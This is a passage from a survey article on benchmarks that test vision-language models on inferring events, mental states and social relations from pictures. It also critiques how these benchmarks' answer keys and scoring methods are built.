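Adding the picture to the description raised the average by about 11 points, and by 13 for later events. In one case, the model without the picture described a woman getting off a stage, although the picture shows her in the audience. But the description alone was more useful than the picture alone. Its writer had already recognised what was going on, which seems to have been the harder part for these early systems. Later events were the hardest to infer for every model in the table and for people.

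### Sherlock

*The Abduction of Sherlock Holmes* (Hessel, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) let workers choose what kinds of inference to write, whereas VisualCOMET specified them. Its dataset, Sherlock, has 363,000 pairs of clues and inferences for 103,000 pictures, mostly ordinary photographs, with some VCR stills. Workers drew a box around a clue, such as people wearing nametags, and wrote what it suggested, such as that the people don't know each other. They rated 31% of their inferences definite, 51% likely and 18% possible.

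Given this freedom, annotators wrote about a person in only 36% of a sample of 150 clues. Sherlock therefore tests inference from visual evidence in general, and only part of it is about minds.

A model in this study takes a picture, a marked region and a proposed inference, and returns a score for how plausible the inference is. The researchers used these scores for three tasks:

- In retrieval, the model looks for the inference that a worker wrote about a region among roughly 1,000 candidates. The best system, a version of the image-and-text model CLIP, ranked it first 33.4% of the time, against 0.1% for random guessing.
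- In localization, the model matches the inferences about a picture to the regions that support them. The best system got 87.2% right and a human rater 92.3%, with a chance rate of 30%.
- In comparison, the model ranks ten plausible inferences about the same region, and the researchers check its ranking against human ratings.

On the comparison task, the best system scored 27.1 and people 42.3. These are not percentages of correct answers. For every two inferences that a person rated differently, the researchers checked whether the model put them in the same order, then rescaled the accuracy so that guessing would score zero:

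$$\text{score} = 2 \times (\text{accuracy} - 50)$$

The best system therefore ordered about 63.6% of pairs correctly, while people agreed with one another on about 71.2%. This gap of under eight points is smaller than it appears from the published scores. The task was also unusually hard for this system, because the researchers had chosen inferences that a smaller version of CLIP wrongly preferred to the worker's inference.

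The picture mattered here too. A model given the worker's clue in words but not the picture scored 19.3 on the comparison task. Chipped paint and rusty umbrella poles, for example, suggest neglect, but only the rest of the scene shows that this is beach furniture that nobody brings in at night.

### What newer models can do

The systems in both studies are far older than today's vision-language models, and published scores on either dataset for models from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. Newer tests give a better idea of current abilities, though most cover physical events or use small models.

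In *NL-Eye*, Ventura, Toker and colleagues (2024) showed models one generated picture and asked which of two others was more likely to have led to it, followed from it or happened at the same time. A model had to choose correctly with the two options in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. People scored 85%, and the best model, GPT-4o, scored 60%. When written descriptions replaced the pictures, GPT-4o scored 80%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the models failed mainly at interpreting the pictures. They are probably right, but a short description also makes the task easier by mentioning only the details that matter.

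*What's Missing in Vision-Language Models?* (Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can identify which of two visible events caused the other. It turns "why" questions from VCR and another dataset into pairs of sentences that differ only in the direction of cause. For a picture of a woman in the rain, one sentence says that the rain caused her to hold an umbrella, and the other says that her holding an umbrella caused the rain. On the VCR pictures, people chose correctly 98% of the time, while 13 models scored between 44% and 57%, where chance is 50%. A language model without access to the pictures scored 56%, better than all but one of the 13 models.

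This test mostly measures whether a model understands sentences about causes, since no one needs a picture to know that umbrellas don't cause rain. The models were also small, and several were built only to match pictures with captions, so the results are weak evidence about larger models.

Leading models did well on physical causes in *CCRV-Bench* (Gao, Wu and Chang, 2026). The benchmark has 800 questions about 100 photographs, including what is causing an object's current state, what will happen to it next, and what would happen if someone removed its support. An answer earned a third of the credit each for the right objects, the right mechanism and the right conclusion, but each part counted only if the earlier ones were correct. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90.7%, GPT-5.5 89.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 87.3%.

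These models predicted what would happen next about as well as they diagnosed causes, whereas later events were the hardest part of VisualCOMET. The difference makes sense because an unsupported vase will almost certainly fall, while a man who has just been insulted could shout, laugh or walk out.

The scores dropped when Gao and colleagues added further requirements. When the models also had to give the coordinates of the relevant object, GPT-5.5 scored 75.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32.3%. A wrong location raises doubts about whether the model based its answer on the right part of the picture, though its explanation may still be correct.

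*The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* (Hoang and Hasan, 2026) tested eight open models on questions such as what a strong wind would do to beach umbrellas. The models also had to write the steps as a chain, such as "strong wind → force on umbrellas → umbrellas topple". Seven models scored 6 to 8 out of 10 for their ordinary answers but below 2.5 for their chains. Hoang and Hasan take this as evidence that the models write fluently without understanding causes. However, many chains were blank or malformed, so some models may have understood the cause and failed at the format.

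None of these tests shows how well leading models infer what people in a still image did earlier or will do next. A small study, *How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?* (2025), comes closer, using 30 pictures and open-ended answers. Models from the GPT-4 family mostly made reasonable predictions, often suggesting practical steps for dealing with a conflict or distress. But these suggestions may work better as advice than as predictions, because people in the middle of a quarrel often don't take practical steps.

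### From individual minds to a group's decision

*GroupToM-Bench* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can work out what a whole group will do next, and why. Each of the 240 scenarios consists of one generated still image and a conversation transcript. Each scenario has thirteen questions, which progress from what individuals believe and want to what the group ends up doing.

In one scenario, four doctors discuss a brain scan. Dr. Hale, a senior neurologist, says early on that it looks like a tumor, and a radiologist backs him. Dr. Rivera, the most junior of the four, thinks it is too early to be sure. She doesn't want to confront a senior colleague without decisive evidence, so she stops arguing and says, "Understood." The group now looks more united than it is. Hale's seniority and his control of the discussion make his view hard to challenge, so the expected outcome is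 that the team will treat the abnormality as a tumor until stronger evidence turns up. In the final question, the model must explain how the group reached this outcome.

| | Beliefs | Desires | Intentions | Group tension | Constraints | Outcome | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.7 | 90.5 | 88.4 | 89.4 | 90.1 | 89.2 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.9 | 77.1 | 73.9 | 53.1 | 59.7 | 48.3 | 64.2 |
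| GPT-5 | 76.7 | 74.1 | 72.3 | 50.5 | 56.9 | 45.0 | 61.0 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 50.3 | 47.2 | 48.6 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.3 | 68.8 | 69.6 | 37.3 | 47.8 | 34.3 | 53.6 |

Models answer the constraint and explanation questions in their own words, and GPT-5 grades the answers. The other columns come from multiple-choice questions with four options, any number of which may be correct. A model must select exactly the right set, so random guessing scores 6.7%. Even among the multiple-choice questions, the models did far worse on questions about the group than on questions about individuals, while people did about equally well on both.

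Tang and colleagues examined 100 wrong predictions of outcomes by GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-8B. The most common mistake was predicting that the group would reach a sensible agreement, which accounted for 48% of GPT-4o's errors and 61% of Qwen's. The researchers conclude that models treat a group's decision as the sum of its members' wishes and fail to account for pressure and hierarchy. But they had designed the scenarios around points where such simple reasoning fails. A model that predicts sensible agreement might do better on a sample of ordinary meetings, since some of those do end in agreement.

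Removing the picture lowered scores only slightly, by an average of 1.9 points for GPT-4o and 4.0 for people, so this is mainly a test of understanding conversations.

Some answer options are also too similar. One question asks what Rivera believes before she goes along with the group. The answer key marks as wrong the option that the tumor reading is understandable but the group may be settling on it faster than the scan warrants. Yet the official explanation gives almost exactly this reason for her hesitation. A model that selects this option along with the three correct ones scores zero.

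### Several pasts for one picture

The answer key for Rivera's beliefs is at least based on a written conversation, but a picture alone often fits several different causes. Suppose a film still shows a woman in a hospital corridor with her hands over her face while a doctor walks away. The doctor may have told her that her husband has died, that he will survive, or that she is seriously ill herself. If the key lists only the death, a model that answers "she is relieved that her husband will live" gets no credit, even though its answer also fits the picture.

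Offering four options doesn't necessarily help. If the relief is one of the distractors, a model that chooses it loses the point for a reasonable answer. Leaving it out can give the item a clear best answer, but the item then no longer tests whether the model would have thought of the relief by itself.

The highest score a model can expect also depends on where the answer key comes from. Suppose that, from what is visible in the corridor, the death is 50% likely, the good news 30% and the woman's own illness 20%. Across many such stills, a model that always chose the most likely explanation would be right only half the time if the key recorded what happened in each film, but it could get full marks if the key recorded what most viewers thought had happened. A low score on a test based on the films' actual events may therefore reflect the uncertainty of the scenes more than weak reasoning.

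Questions about the next event can sometimes avoid this problem. Whatever the doctor said, the woman will probably phone someone in her family soon. A prediction that fits every likely past is easier to defend than a guess about which one happened, but it reveals less about whether the model understood her situation.

Test builders have tried several ways to ensure that each question has a single defensible answer. Gao and colleagues excluded physical relations with several equally plausible mechanisms. The question-writing instructions for *FutureOmni* (2026), a video benchmark, forbid distractors that describe a common-sense outcome more likely than what really happened. Someone must still judge which outcome is more likely.

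Asking which of two explanations is more plausible is fairer, because the other one doesn't have to be impossible. Even so, one item in *NL-Eye* shows a wallet with a family photo and asks whether its owner's hand is more likely to have a wedding ring. The expected answer is yes, but Ventura and colleagues acknowledge that he might be married without wearing a ring, have a family without being married, or carry the photo in memory of someone he lost. People voted unanimously on only 67.6% of the benchmark's items.

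Sherlock's comparison task suits this kind of uncertainty best, because it has no single right answer. In the hospital example, a model would get credit for ranking bad news above good news, and both above the idea that the woman is playing hide-and-seek. But people agreed on the order of only about 71% of pairs in Sherlock. As on the Eyes Test, a model could therefore outscore individual people just by predicting what most people would say.

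## Social relations between people in a picture

Viewers of the Cookie Theft drawing have to infer that the woman is the children's mother. Tests of social relation recognition consist entirely of such inferences. A model gets a photograph with boxes around two people and chooses the label that best describes their relation, such as friends, a couple or colleagues. A relation helps to explain a person's mental state, although it isn't one itself. For instance, a hand on a shoulder means something different between spouses than between a manager and a new employee.

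### PIPA and PISC

The two founding datasets date from 2017. *A Domain Based Approach to Social Relation Recognition* (Sun, Schiele and Fritz, 2017) added relation labels to People in Photo Album (PIPA), an existing collection of Flickr photographs. *Dual-Glance Model for Deciphering Social Relationships* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) introduced a new dataset, People in Social Context (PISC). The table's count of PIPA photographs comes from *Visual Social Relationship Recognition* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2018), which extends the work on PISC.

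| | PIPA relations | PISC |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 8,570 | 22,670 |
| Labelled pairs of people | 26,915 | 76,568 |
| Sources | Flickr albums | Photo datasets, social media and search engines |
| Labels | 16 relations in five domains | Friends, family, couple, professional, commercial, no relation |
| Annotators | The same five people throughout | Five crowd workers per picture |

PIPA's labels follow a psychological theory that divides social life into five domains. "Attachment" includes parents and grandparents with children, "reciprocity" includes friends and siblings, and "mating" includes lovers and spouses. "Hierarchical power" includes teachers with students and leaders with subordinates, and "coalitional groups" includes colleagues, bandmates and sports teams. PISC has fewer labels. "Professional" means that two people know each other through work, as a coach and a player do,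 and "commercial" means that one is paying the other for goods or a service.

The PIPA annotators could give each pair up to three labels. Sun and colleagues kept the 82.6% of pairs for which at least three of the five annotators gave exactly the same answer. All five agreed on 42% of pairs. The PISC researchers took the majority label as the answer and discarded pairs on which the votes split 2-2-1.

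Some relations are much rarer than others. Li, Wong and colleagues found that seven of PIPA's 16 relations each involve at most 40 different people, and that four have fewer than 20 pairs in the test set. Overall accuracy on PIPA is therefore a poor measure of how well a model recognizes those relations. PISC has relatively few couples and commercial pairs, but its test set has about 600 pairs for each label.

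Their own system first examined the two people and then the objects and people around them. It correctly labelled 76.3% of couples but only 35.4% of friends. It confused friends, family and couples with one another more often than with people who knew each other through work or business, plausibly because people in all three groups may hug, eat together or sit close.

### Siblings or a couple, colleagues or friends

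A photograph of a man and a woman in their thirties laughing on a park bench may not show whether they are siblings or a couple. If they are wearing the same company's lanyards, they could be colleagues, friends or both. PISC makes annotators choose one label, and the choice also affects the broader label, because PISC counts friends as "intimate" and professional relations as "non-intimate". It also treats "couple" and "family" as separate answers, although married people are both.

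Such cases are common. In PIPA, the five annotators between them chose at least two different relations for 47% of pairs. One photograph of two men drew four plausible answers: friends, colleagues, leader and subordinate, or trainer and trainee.

Li, Wong and colleagues argue that minority answers are "not necessarily wrong" and can help in training. If four of five annotators choose "friends", their method trains the system to give that label a probability of 80% instead of 100%. Training on the shares of votes, and adding about 3,400 pairs without a clear majority, raised mean average precision (the ranking measure used for EMOTIC) from 65.2% to 68.3%. The disagreements therefore contained useful information, but the test set included only pairs with a clear majority, so the improvement doesn't show how well the system handles an ambiguous pair.

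Even an undisputed label like "father and daughter" can leave out most of what matters about a relation, such as whether the two are close or barely speak. *PIVOTS-Bench* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces labels with five-point scales for power, involvement, pleasantness, purpose, permanence and cooperation. The model watches videos with dialogue and rates how each person sees the relation, because the two may see it differently. On the larger of the benchmark's two sets, GPT-5 matched the answer key 56.9% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 47.7%, where chance is 20%. GPT-5's lead may not be real, because the researchers had GPT-5 draft the answer key and then changed only about a quarter of its scores.

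### How age, clothing and setting stand in for the relation

Sun and colleagues tested how well a system could recognise PIPA's relations from one kind of visual information at a time. Accuracy was 52.4% with features for people's activity, 51.4% with clothing, 46.6% with gender in the body region, and 42.8% with age in the head region. Combining all twelve kinds gave 57.2%, less than six points above clothing alone. The clothing features may have included other information, since they came from a network that processed the whole body region. Accuracy from a single cue also looks better when a few relations make up much of the test.

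These cues are often good evidence. A large age gap makes parent and child more likely, and matching uniforms suggest a team. But the cues reflect what people in a given relation usually look like, so they can mislead when a pair is unusual. The clothing features gave "colleagues" for a couple dressed alike, apparently for an event. For a picture of a grandmother crawling towards a baby, the age and gender features each gave the right answer, but the combined system chose "friends" because activity and clothing had more influence.

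The setting can help or mislead in the same way. The PISC paper reports that adding scene-type information made a simpler version of its system worse, and concludes that social relations are independent of scene type. That conclusion is too strong, because the full system improved when it could pick out particular objects around the pair, such as a cake, a games controller or a shop's shelves. In one failure, it relied on a whiteboard when the informative objects were vegetables.

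The answer keys partly depend on the same cues. Sun and colleagues told annotators which visible signs go with each domain. For example, two people in uniform working in a factory should be "colleagues". They also showed annotators stock photographs, which they describe as mostly posed to convey a concept. This probably made the labels more consistent, but it also made them closer to stereotypes. Nobody asked the people in the pictures how they were related, so the key records their apparent relation, much as most emotion tests record apparent emotion.

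Gender is a particularly risky cue. Li, Zhao and colleagues say their system mistook two friends for a couple because it failed to recognise gender. Their explanation seems to assume that two people of the same gender are not a couple. A system that learned this rule could misclassify nearly all same-gender couples and still score well on a dataset that contains few of them.

Tests of kinship from faces are an extreme case in which a model can use the setting to guess the relation. These tests show two cropped faces and ask whether the people are related. People find this hard, and averaged 67% in an early experiment described in *Survey on the Analysis and Modeling of Visual Kinship* (2020). *From Same Photo* (Dawson, Zisserman and Nellåker, 2018) trained a classifier only to detect whether two faces came from the same photograph, using group pictures of people unlikely to be related, such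 as colleagues at business meetings. The classifier was not trained to detect family resemblance, but it scored 90.2% on one kinship test, where people scored 74%. Many of the related pairs in that test had been cropped from the same family photograph, so they shared lighting, background and image quality. On a larger test, the classifier scored only 58.6%. PIPA and PISC avoid this particular shortcut because both people are always in the same photograph.

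### SocialGPT

If much of the evidence consists of ages, clothes, activities and objects, a written description might be enough to recognise a relation. Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *SocialGPT*, tested a system that works this way:

1. A program called Segment Anything separates the picture into people and objects.
2. BLIP-2, an early vision-language model, writes a caption for each of them and for the whole picture. It also answers questions about each person's age and gender and about the social setting or event.
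3. The system gives every person and object a symbol, such as P1 or O2, so that the text can refer to them without coordinates.
4. GPT-3.5 turns all this into a "social story", a paragraph describing who and what is in the picture and where they are in relation to one another.
5. A language model reads the story, definitions of the possible relations and one worked example. It then names the relation between, say, P1 and P2 and explains its choice.

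SocialGPT got 66.7% right on PIPA and 65.1% on PISC when an open language model, Vicuna-13B, made the final choice. The best earlier systems in the comparison scored 65.3% and 64.7%, but unlike SocialGPT, they had trained on labelled examples from the datasets. SocialGPT's score on PIPA rose to 69.2% when the researchers used PIPA's training data to choose better wording for the prompt.

The model that chose the relation worked from a paragraph based on the picture and never saw the picture itself, so a paragraph can hold enough information to match systems trained on thousands of labelled pairs. This suggests that these tests depend heavily on facts that are easy to put into words, and perhaps less on a subtle glance or the way two people stand. But about a third of the answers were still wrong. Some of those errors may come from details that the paragraph left out, and others from debatable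 labels.

Accuracy depended heavily on the text given to the language model and on which language model was used. In tests with the smaller Vicuna-7B, which scored 61.6% on PIPA, removing the captions of individual people and objects lowered the score by 9 points. Giving the model the separate captions instead of a connected story lowered it by 16, and removing the worked example lowered it by 18. Removing the questions about age, gender and setting lowered it by less than 2 points, possibly because the ordinary captions already included phrases such as "a little girl" or "an elderly man". Llama2-13B scored only 37.9% with the same system.

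BLIP-2 scored 35.8% when the researchers asked it directly for the relation, although the stories were built from its own captions. Evidently, its captions contained much of the necessary evidence, but it could not infer the right relation from them. GPT-4V, a much stronger model, scored 59.7% when asked directly. The comparison with GPT-4V is less informative because SocialGPT's language model also had definitions and a worked example.

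Describing a scene in words for a language model to interpret can also introduce that model's prejudices. *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction* (2024) gives the example of a conversation between spouses. Llama2-7B judged their relationship romantic when the speakers had names of different genders, but not when the same conversation used names of one gender. SocialGPT asks for each person's gender, so its final answers could show the same bias.

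### SocialFusion and "social degradation"

SocialGPT's results suggest that reasoning in words can make up for a weak vision-language model. In *SocialFusion*, Tahboub, Shi and colleagues (2025) looked for a problem earlier in the process, in the visual encoder, the part of a vision-language model that turns a picture into numbers for the language model to use. The encoder usually learns from pictures first, then trains further with a language model on large amounts of general image and text data. Tahboub and colleagues found that this later training tends to make the encoder worse at social tasks, an effect they call "social degradation".

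They compared the encoders of three small vision-language models before and after the joint training. The five tasks were recognising gestures, facial expressions and PISC relations, finding where someone is looking, and judging whether a person is looking at the camera wearer. In one experiment, they put both versions of each encoder into the same larger system and trained it on each task. In another, they trained only a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the encoder's output to check how easily it could extract the relevant information. The table shows mean average precision for PISC relations.

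| Encoder from | Larger system, before | Larger system, after | Linear probe, before | Linear probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 85.6 | 87.3 | 72.2 | 71.2 |
| MolmoE | 88.0 | 75.8 | 68.9 | 57.8 |
| Sail-VL 1.5 | 86.6 | 85.8 | 77.6 | 76.1 |

Performance on social relations fell substantially in only one of the three models, and Qwen2-VL's encoder improved on this task in the larger system. The evidence for social degradation therefore comes more from the other tasks. For example, Qwen2-VL's encoder became clearly worse at locating what someone was looking at.

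The researchers also checked whether the joint training made the tasks interfere, meaning that an adjustment that helped one task would hurt another. Interference rose slightly but stayed below the level that counts as conflict. They conclude that the main problem is that social information becomes harder to extract from the encoder's output.

Their proposed model, SocialFusion, uses a CLIP encoder that has not gone through the joint training. They keep this encoder fixed and train a small connector between it and a language model, along with a small add-on to the language model. Training on all five tasks together gave better results on every task than training on each separately. On the PISC test set, SocialFusion scored 88.5, against 79.5 for the previous best published system and 63.2 for the original 2017 system.

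However, after training on the same five tasks, the ordinary Qwen2-VL model scored 95.2 on the PISC validation set, compared with 90.1 for SocialFusion. Social degradation therefore doesn't prevent a vision-language model from learning to recognise relations. The three models were also small, so the experiments are weak evidence about whether today's leading models have the same problem.

### Friends or strangers

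When the answer key comes from the people being judged, a test can measure whether a judgment is true and not just whether it matches what observers think. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests judgments of whether two people already knew each other or were meeting for the first time. It uses 20-second clips of real conversations, not still images. Every pair was discussing a question such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible, so the topic revealed little about whether they knew each other.

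Half of the 96 pairs were strangers, and the pairs were balanced for gender and recording site. The researchers compared 26 models with three panels of about 90 people, who read a transcript, listened to the clip or watched it with sound. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where chance is 50%.

| | Transcript | Sound | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 49.9 | 56.3 | 60.9 |
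| Majority vote of people | 51.0 | 63.5 | 71.9 |
| Best model | 56.2 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

With only 96 pairs, none of the differences between the best model and the majority vote is statistically reliable. Only three of the 26 models, all from Google, did clearly better than chance.

The best models usually favoured the answer "stranger". On video, the top model recognised 91.7% of strangers but only 41.7% of pairs who knew each other, while the majority vote of people got 74.5% and 70.2%. Girard and colleagues used d′, a standard measure that is zero for guessing, to assess how well the model and the people could tell the two groups apart, separately from any preference for one answer. The model scored 1.12 and the people 1.16, so they were almost equally good at this. Under the usual assumptions behind d′, the model would have got about 71% right if it had favoured neither answer.

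People did 4.5 points better when they could see and hear the pair than when they could only hear them. Of the three models tested both ways, one improved by about 3 points and two got worse. Because the video always included sound, these results don't show how much anyone could tell from the picture alone. Earlier research found that friends more often laugh together or straight after each other, and that listeners take quick replies as a sign of connection, but a photograph can't show either very well.

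*Hierarchical Multimodal Interaction Reasoning for Dyadic Relationship Recognition* (Tang, Dogan et al., 2026) reports more recent scores for systems trained on video. The researchers used 2,738 videos from the same source as FriendBench, with each pair labelled as strangers, acquaintances, friends, family or a couple. Their system's accuracy ranged from 51.6% for strangers to 75.1% for couples, and averaged 63.0% across the five labels. Chance is 20%. Two methods designed for still images, which the researchers adapted by combining features from many frames, averaged 39.8% and 40.7%.

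The lack of sound and speech doesn't explain most of that gap. Using only faces, the new system had a mean average precision of 63.8%, against 36.1% and 43.0% for the two adapted methods. It uses more detailed facial information than they do, including gaze and changes in expression over time. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of movement from that of better features, so it can't show how much a single frame would have revealed about the relation.

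## Answer keys and scoring

A few of the tests described so far have answers that can be checked against a fact, such as where the ball was or whether two people had met before. In most of the others, people decided which answers count as correct. The key may come from what the person who drew or posed for the scene intended, from a majority vote among annotators, or from the full distribution of their answers.

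An answer key based on the author's intention gives every item a definite answer, but viewers may not see what the author meant. A key based on a majority vote matches the most common reading, but doesn't record how common that reading was. Suppose seven of ten people label a face "surprise" and three label it "fear". Under the majority key, a model that answers "surprise" gets the point, while one that answers "fear" gets nothing, the same score as for "disgust", which nobody chose.

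Suppose 70% of people label a face "surprise" and 30% label it "fear". Researchers can give each answer credit in proportion to its votes, so that "fear" earns partial credit. But a model would still do best by choosing "surprise" every time, so its score doesn't show whether it recognises that the face is ambiguous. To test that, researchers need to compare the model's probability for each emotion with that emotion's share of the votes. One simple measure adds up the absolute differences and halves the total. A model that is 100% sure of "surprise" is then off by 0.3, and one whose probabilities match the votes is off by zero.

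*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compares the spread of people's answers with that of language models' on short texts with 28 possible labels. All the annotators chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the texts, so an answer key with one label per text would hide disagreement about most of them. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) proposes a similar approach for texts that express several emotions at once.

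Measuring the spread of people's answers takes many annotators. If 80% of people would call a face sad and 20% would call it tired, three annotators will all agree 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³), and the face will look unambiguous. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) warns that estimates of disagreement based on so few labels are biased.

### How a model can seem superhuman

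Suppose that on each item of a 36-item test, 70% of people choose the keyed word. The average person would score 70%, or about 25 items, while a model that always picks the most common answer would score 100%. If people's mistakes were independent, only about three people in a million would get all 36 right. The model would look superhuman, but a large enough group of ordinary people voting on each item would also score 100%.

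This effect is milder in real data. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), three people labelled each text, and language models generally agreed more with the majority label than with the individual annotators. Using the majority label raised agreement by 0.08 on average, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the answer key is a majority label, it is therefore best to compare a model's score with that of a group of people as well as that of the average person.

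For ratings on a scale, researchers can estimate a human ceiling, the best score that the noise in people's ratings allows. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) does this for the emotions that pictures evoke in viewers. On one set of pictures, it splits the raters randomly into two halves and correlates their average ratings. The halves agreed well on most scales but correlated at only 0.69 for arousal. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached at least 98% of the ceiling for disgust, sadness, joy and valence, but only 56% to 68% for arousal. Noisy ratings therefore don't fully explain the model's difficulty with arousal.

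A model that had learned the true average could agree with the full set of ratings better than the halves agree with each other, because each half is noisier than the average of all the raters. The correlation between the halves is therefore not quite the upper limit the study takes it to be, so the shortfall on arousal may be even larger than it looks.

### Disputed pictures

People often disagree about how to label a face. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) used 3,572 small greyscale photographs of faces. Annotators chose among eight labels, with up to ten votes per photograph, and were unanimous on only 28% of the photographs.

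A single careless click can break unanimity, so the researchers' other dataset is a useful comparison. In that dataset, 51 people labelled each picture of things like cats and trucks, and they were unanimous on 35.7% of the pictures. If each person had a 2% chance of a slip, 51 people would all agree about 36% of the time, which matches that figure. At that rate, ten people would all agree 82% of the time, so much of the disagreement about faces probably comes from the faces themselves.

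Singh and Pakrashi trained eight image classifiers on the majority labels. All eight gave the same label to 56.3% of the faces. For 33.5% of the faces, the classifiers were unanimous and the people were not. The researchers also measured how divided people were about each picture:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible labels and $p_i$ is the share of votes for label $i$. The result is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the votes are split evenly among all the labels. Seven votes for "surprise" and three for "fear" give 0.29. Across both datasets, the correlation between this measure and the classifiers' uncertainty was only 0.24 to 0.55. These simple classifiers learned from one label per picture, so vision-language models might do better, but the result shows how training on a majority key can produce a model whose uncertainty doesn't closely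 match the disagreement among voters.

Many test builders discard disputed pictures, as CogBench's did, or disputed questions. *Social Genome* (Mathur, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a video benchmark, dropped any question for which at least two annotators found more than one answer plausible, which removed only 28 of 1,514 questions. Discarding such questions can be sensible, because the fault may lie in the wording of the options.

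Discarding pictures is a bigger loss when the scene itself is ambiguous. Suppose viewers agree on 60 of 100 pictures and are split over the other 40. If the builders keep only the 60 and a model gets 57 of them right, they will report a score of 95% without learning whether the model would have expressed doubt about the other 40 or been just as confident. They could instead put the disputed pictures in a separate set and score the model against the spread of viewers' answers.

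### A cross-cultural answer key

An answer key set by majority vote also depends on who votes. In a Chinese study of the Eyes Test, for example, most participants rejected one of the original answers. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues, December 2025) introduces CulturalToM-VQA, a benchmark built around such differences. It has 5,095 four-option questions about 394 pictures from three existing datasets. The pictures show things like rituals, traditional dress and family gatherings.

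For each picture, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 received some background information and a short summary by a human expert. It then described the scene, listed emotional and cultural cues, and wrote questions, each with a correct answer and three distractors. The questions cover six abilities, including recognising mental states, false beliefs and breaches of social norms, at up to four levels of difficulty. Two annotators with a background in cultural studies reviewed the questions after 40 hours of preparation, and two doctoral researchers settled unclear cases. Of 7,092 questions, 72% passed the automatic checks and this review.

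The best of the ten models tested, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, got 93.9% right overall. False beliefs were the hardest category, with scores ranging from 19% to 83%. In these questions, the picture shows what is happening and the text describes someone who doesn't know all of it. For example, a picture might show relatives hiding with a cake while the question says that the boy at the door thinks everyone has gone out. The model has to answer based on what the boy believes, not what the picture shows.

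The lowest score in that range is below the 25% chance rate, so it probably doesn't measure reasoning alone. Some models may have failed to give a readable answer. Llama-3.2-11B scored 16% overall when asked for a letter, but 64% when it first had to list the objects and relationships in the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell to 39% when told to think step by step, because it often reached the length limit before giving an answer. Doubling the limit brought its score back to 91%.

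People did far better than any model on false beliefs. On a sample of 481 questions from all the categories, three raters averaged 98.2%, and their majority vote scored 98.3%. The low disagreement among raters suggests that the questions are clear, but it doesn't show that people in the cultures concerned would choose the same answers. The key comes from GPT-4.1 and a small group of reviewers, and Al Nazi and colleagues say that it is not an absolute truth about how people in those cultures live. They also accept that some questions have several plausible answers. A stronger check would be to have people from each culture answer the questions about it and compare their answers with the key.

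The reviewers also removed material that stereotyped people or showed them in an undignified light, so the correct answers tend to describe people as content, competent or on good terms. A model that tends to choose pleasant options regardless of the image will therefore score higher than it should.

Accuracy also varied by country. It was often above 95% for Colombia and France, but one model, InternVL-3.5-8B, scored about 70–75% for Argentina and Russia. These comparisons use only 83 pictures across all the countries, so a few odd questions could produce a low score.

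Using a model to write the key can also inflate scores, even if people check its work. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with subjective labels for text. Llama, an open model from Meta, scored 0.44 out of 1 against a key that people made on their own, and 0.79 against a key made by people who had seen Llama's suggestions. It scored 0.62 when the key came from GPT-4, so a model can benefit from a key that a different model wrote. Al Nazi and colleagues did not test GPT-4.1, but this result suggests that the scores of the models they did test could still be somewhat inflated.

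### Choosing an answer or describing the picture

CogBench scores models on the same pictures in two ways. One counts correct answers to multiple-choice questions. In the other, a model gets only the instruction "Describe this image in detail," and its score is the share of the annotators' inferences that its description contains. The table shows Song, Wu and colleagues' results for GPT-4o.

| Kind of reasoning | GPT-4o, multiple choice | GPT-4o, description | People, multiple choice |
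|---|---|---|---|
| Special time | 78% | 51% | 99% |
| Location | 91% | 77% | 96% |
| Character | 77% | 55% | 99% |
| Character relationship | 73% | 37% | 94% |
| Event | 75% | 44% | 96% |
| Event relationship | 73% | 39% | 96% |
| Next moment | 83% | 15% | 96% |
| Mental state | 77% | 40% | 93% |
| Overall | 77% | 43% | 95% |

Lucky guesses explain only a small part of the gap. If GPT-4o guessed at random whenever it couldn't work out the answer, it would have to work out about 69% of the answers to score 77%. To score 83% on questions about the next moment, it would have to work out 77%.

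A larger reason is that the instruction doesn't ask for inferences. Few people asked to describe a picture will say what happens next, but the annotators had instructions to do so. The 15% therefore mainly shows that GPT-4o rarely offered predictions, and the 83% shows that it could usually recognise a good one. Neither figure measures how well it would answer if asked, "What will happen next?"

The format can also change which model scores higher. On multiple-choice questions about mental states, GPT-4o scored 77% and the older GPT-4V scored 69%. In their descriptions, however, GPT-4V mentioned 46% of the mental states and GPT-4o mentioned 40%. The description scores would matter more to someone choosing a model to notice distress without being asked.

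The human score of 95% comes from five people aged 20 to 30, all with a bachelor's degree. This sample is enough to show that most of the questions are answerable, but not to estimate how well people in general would do. There is no comparable human score for descriptions. Healthy speakers leave out a lot when describing the Cookie Theft drawing, so people given the same short instruction might also score well below 95%.

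These results date from 2024, and current models would probably do better. The multiple-choice format can still mislead. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma4-31B got every question right on one multiple-choice task with the pictures removed, apparently because the fixed layout of the questions gave the answers away.

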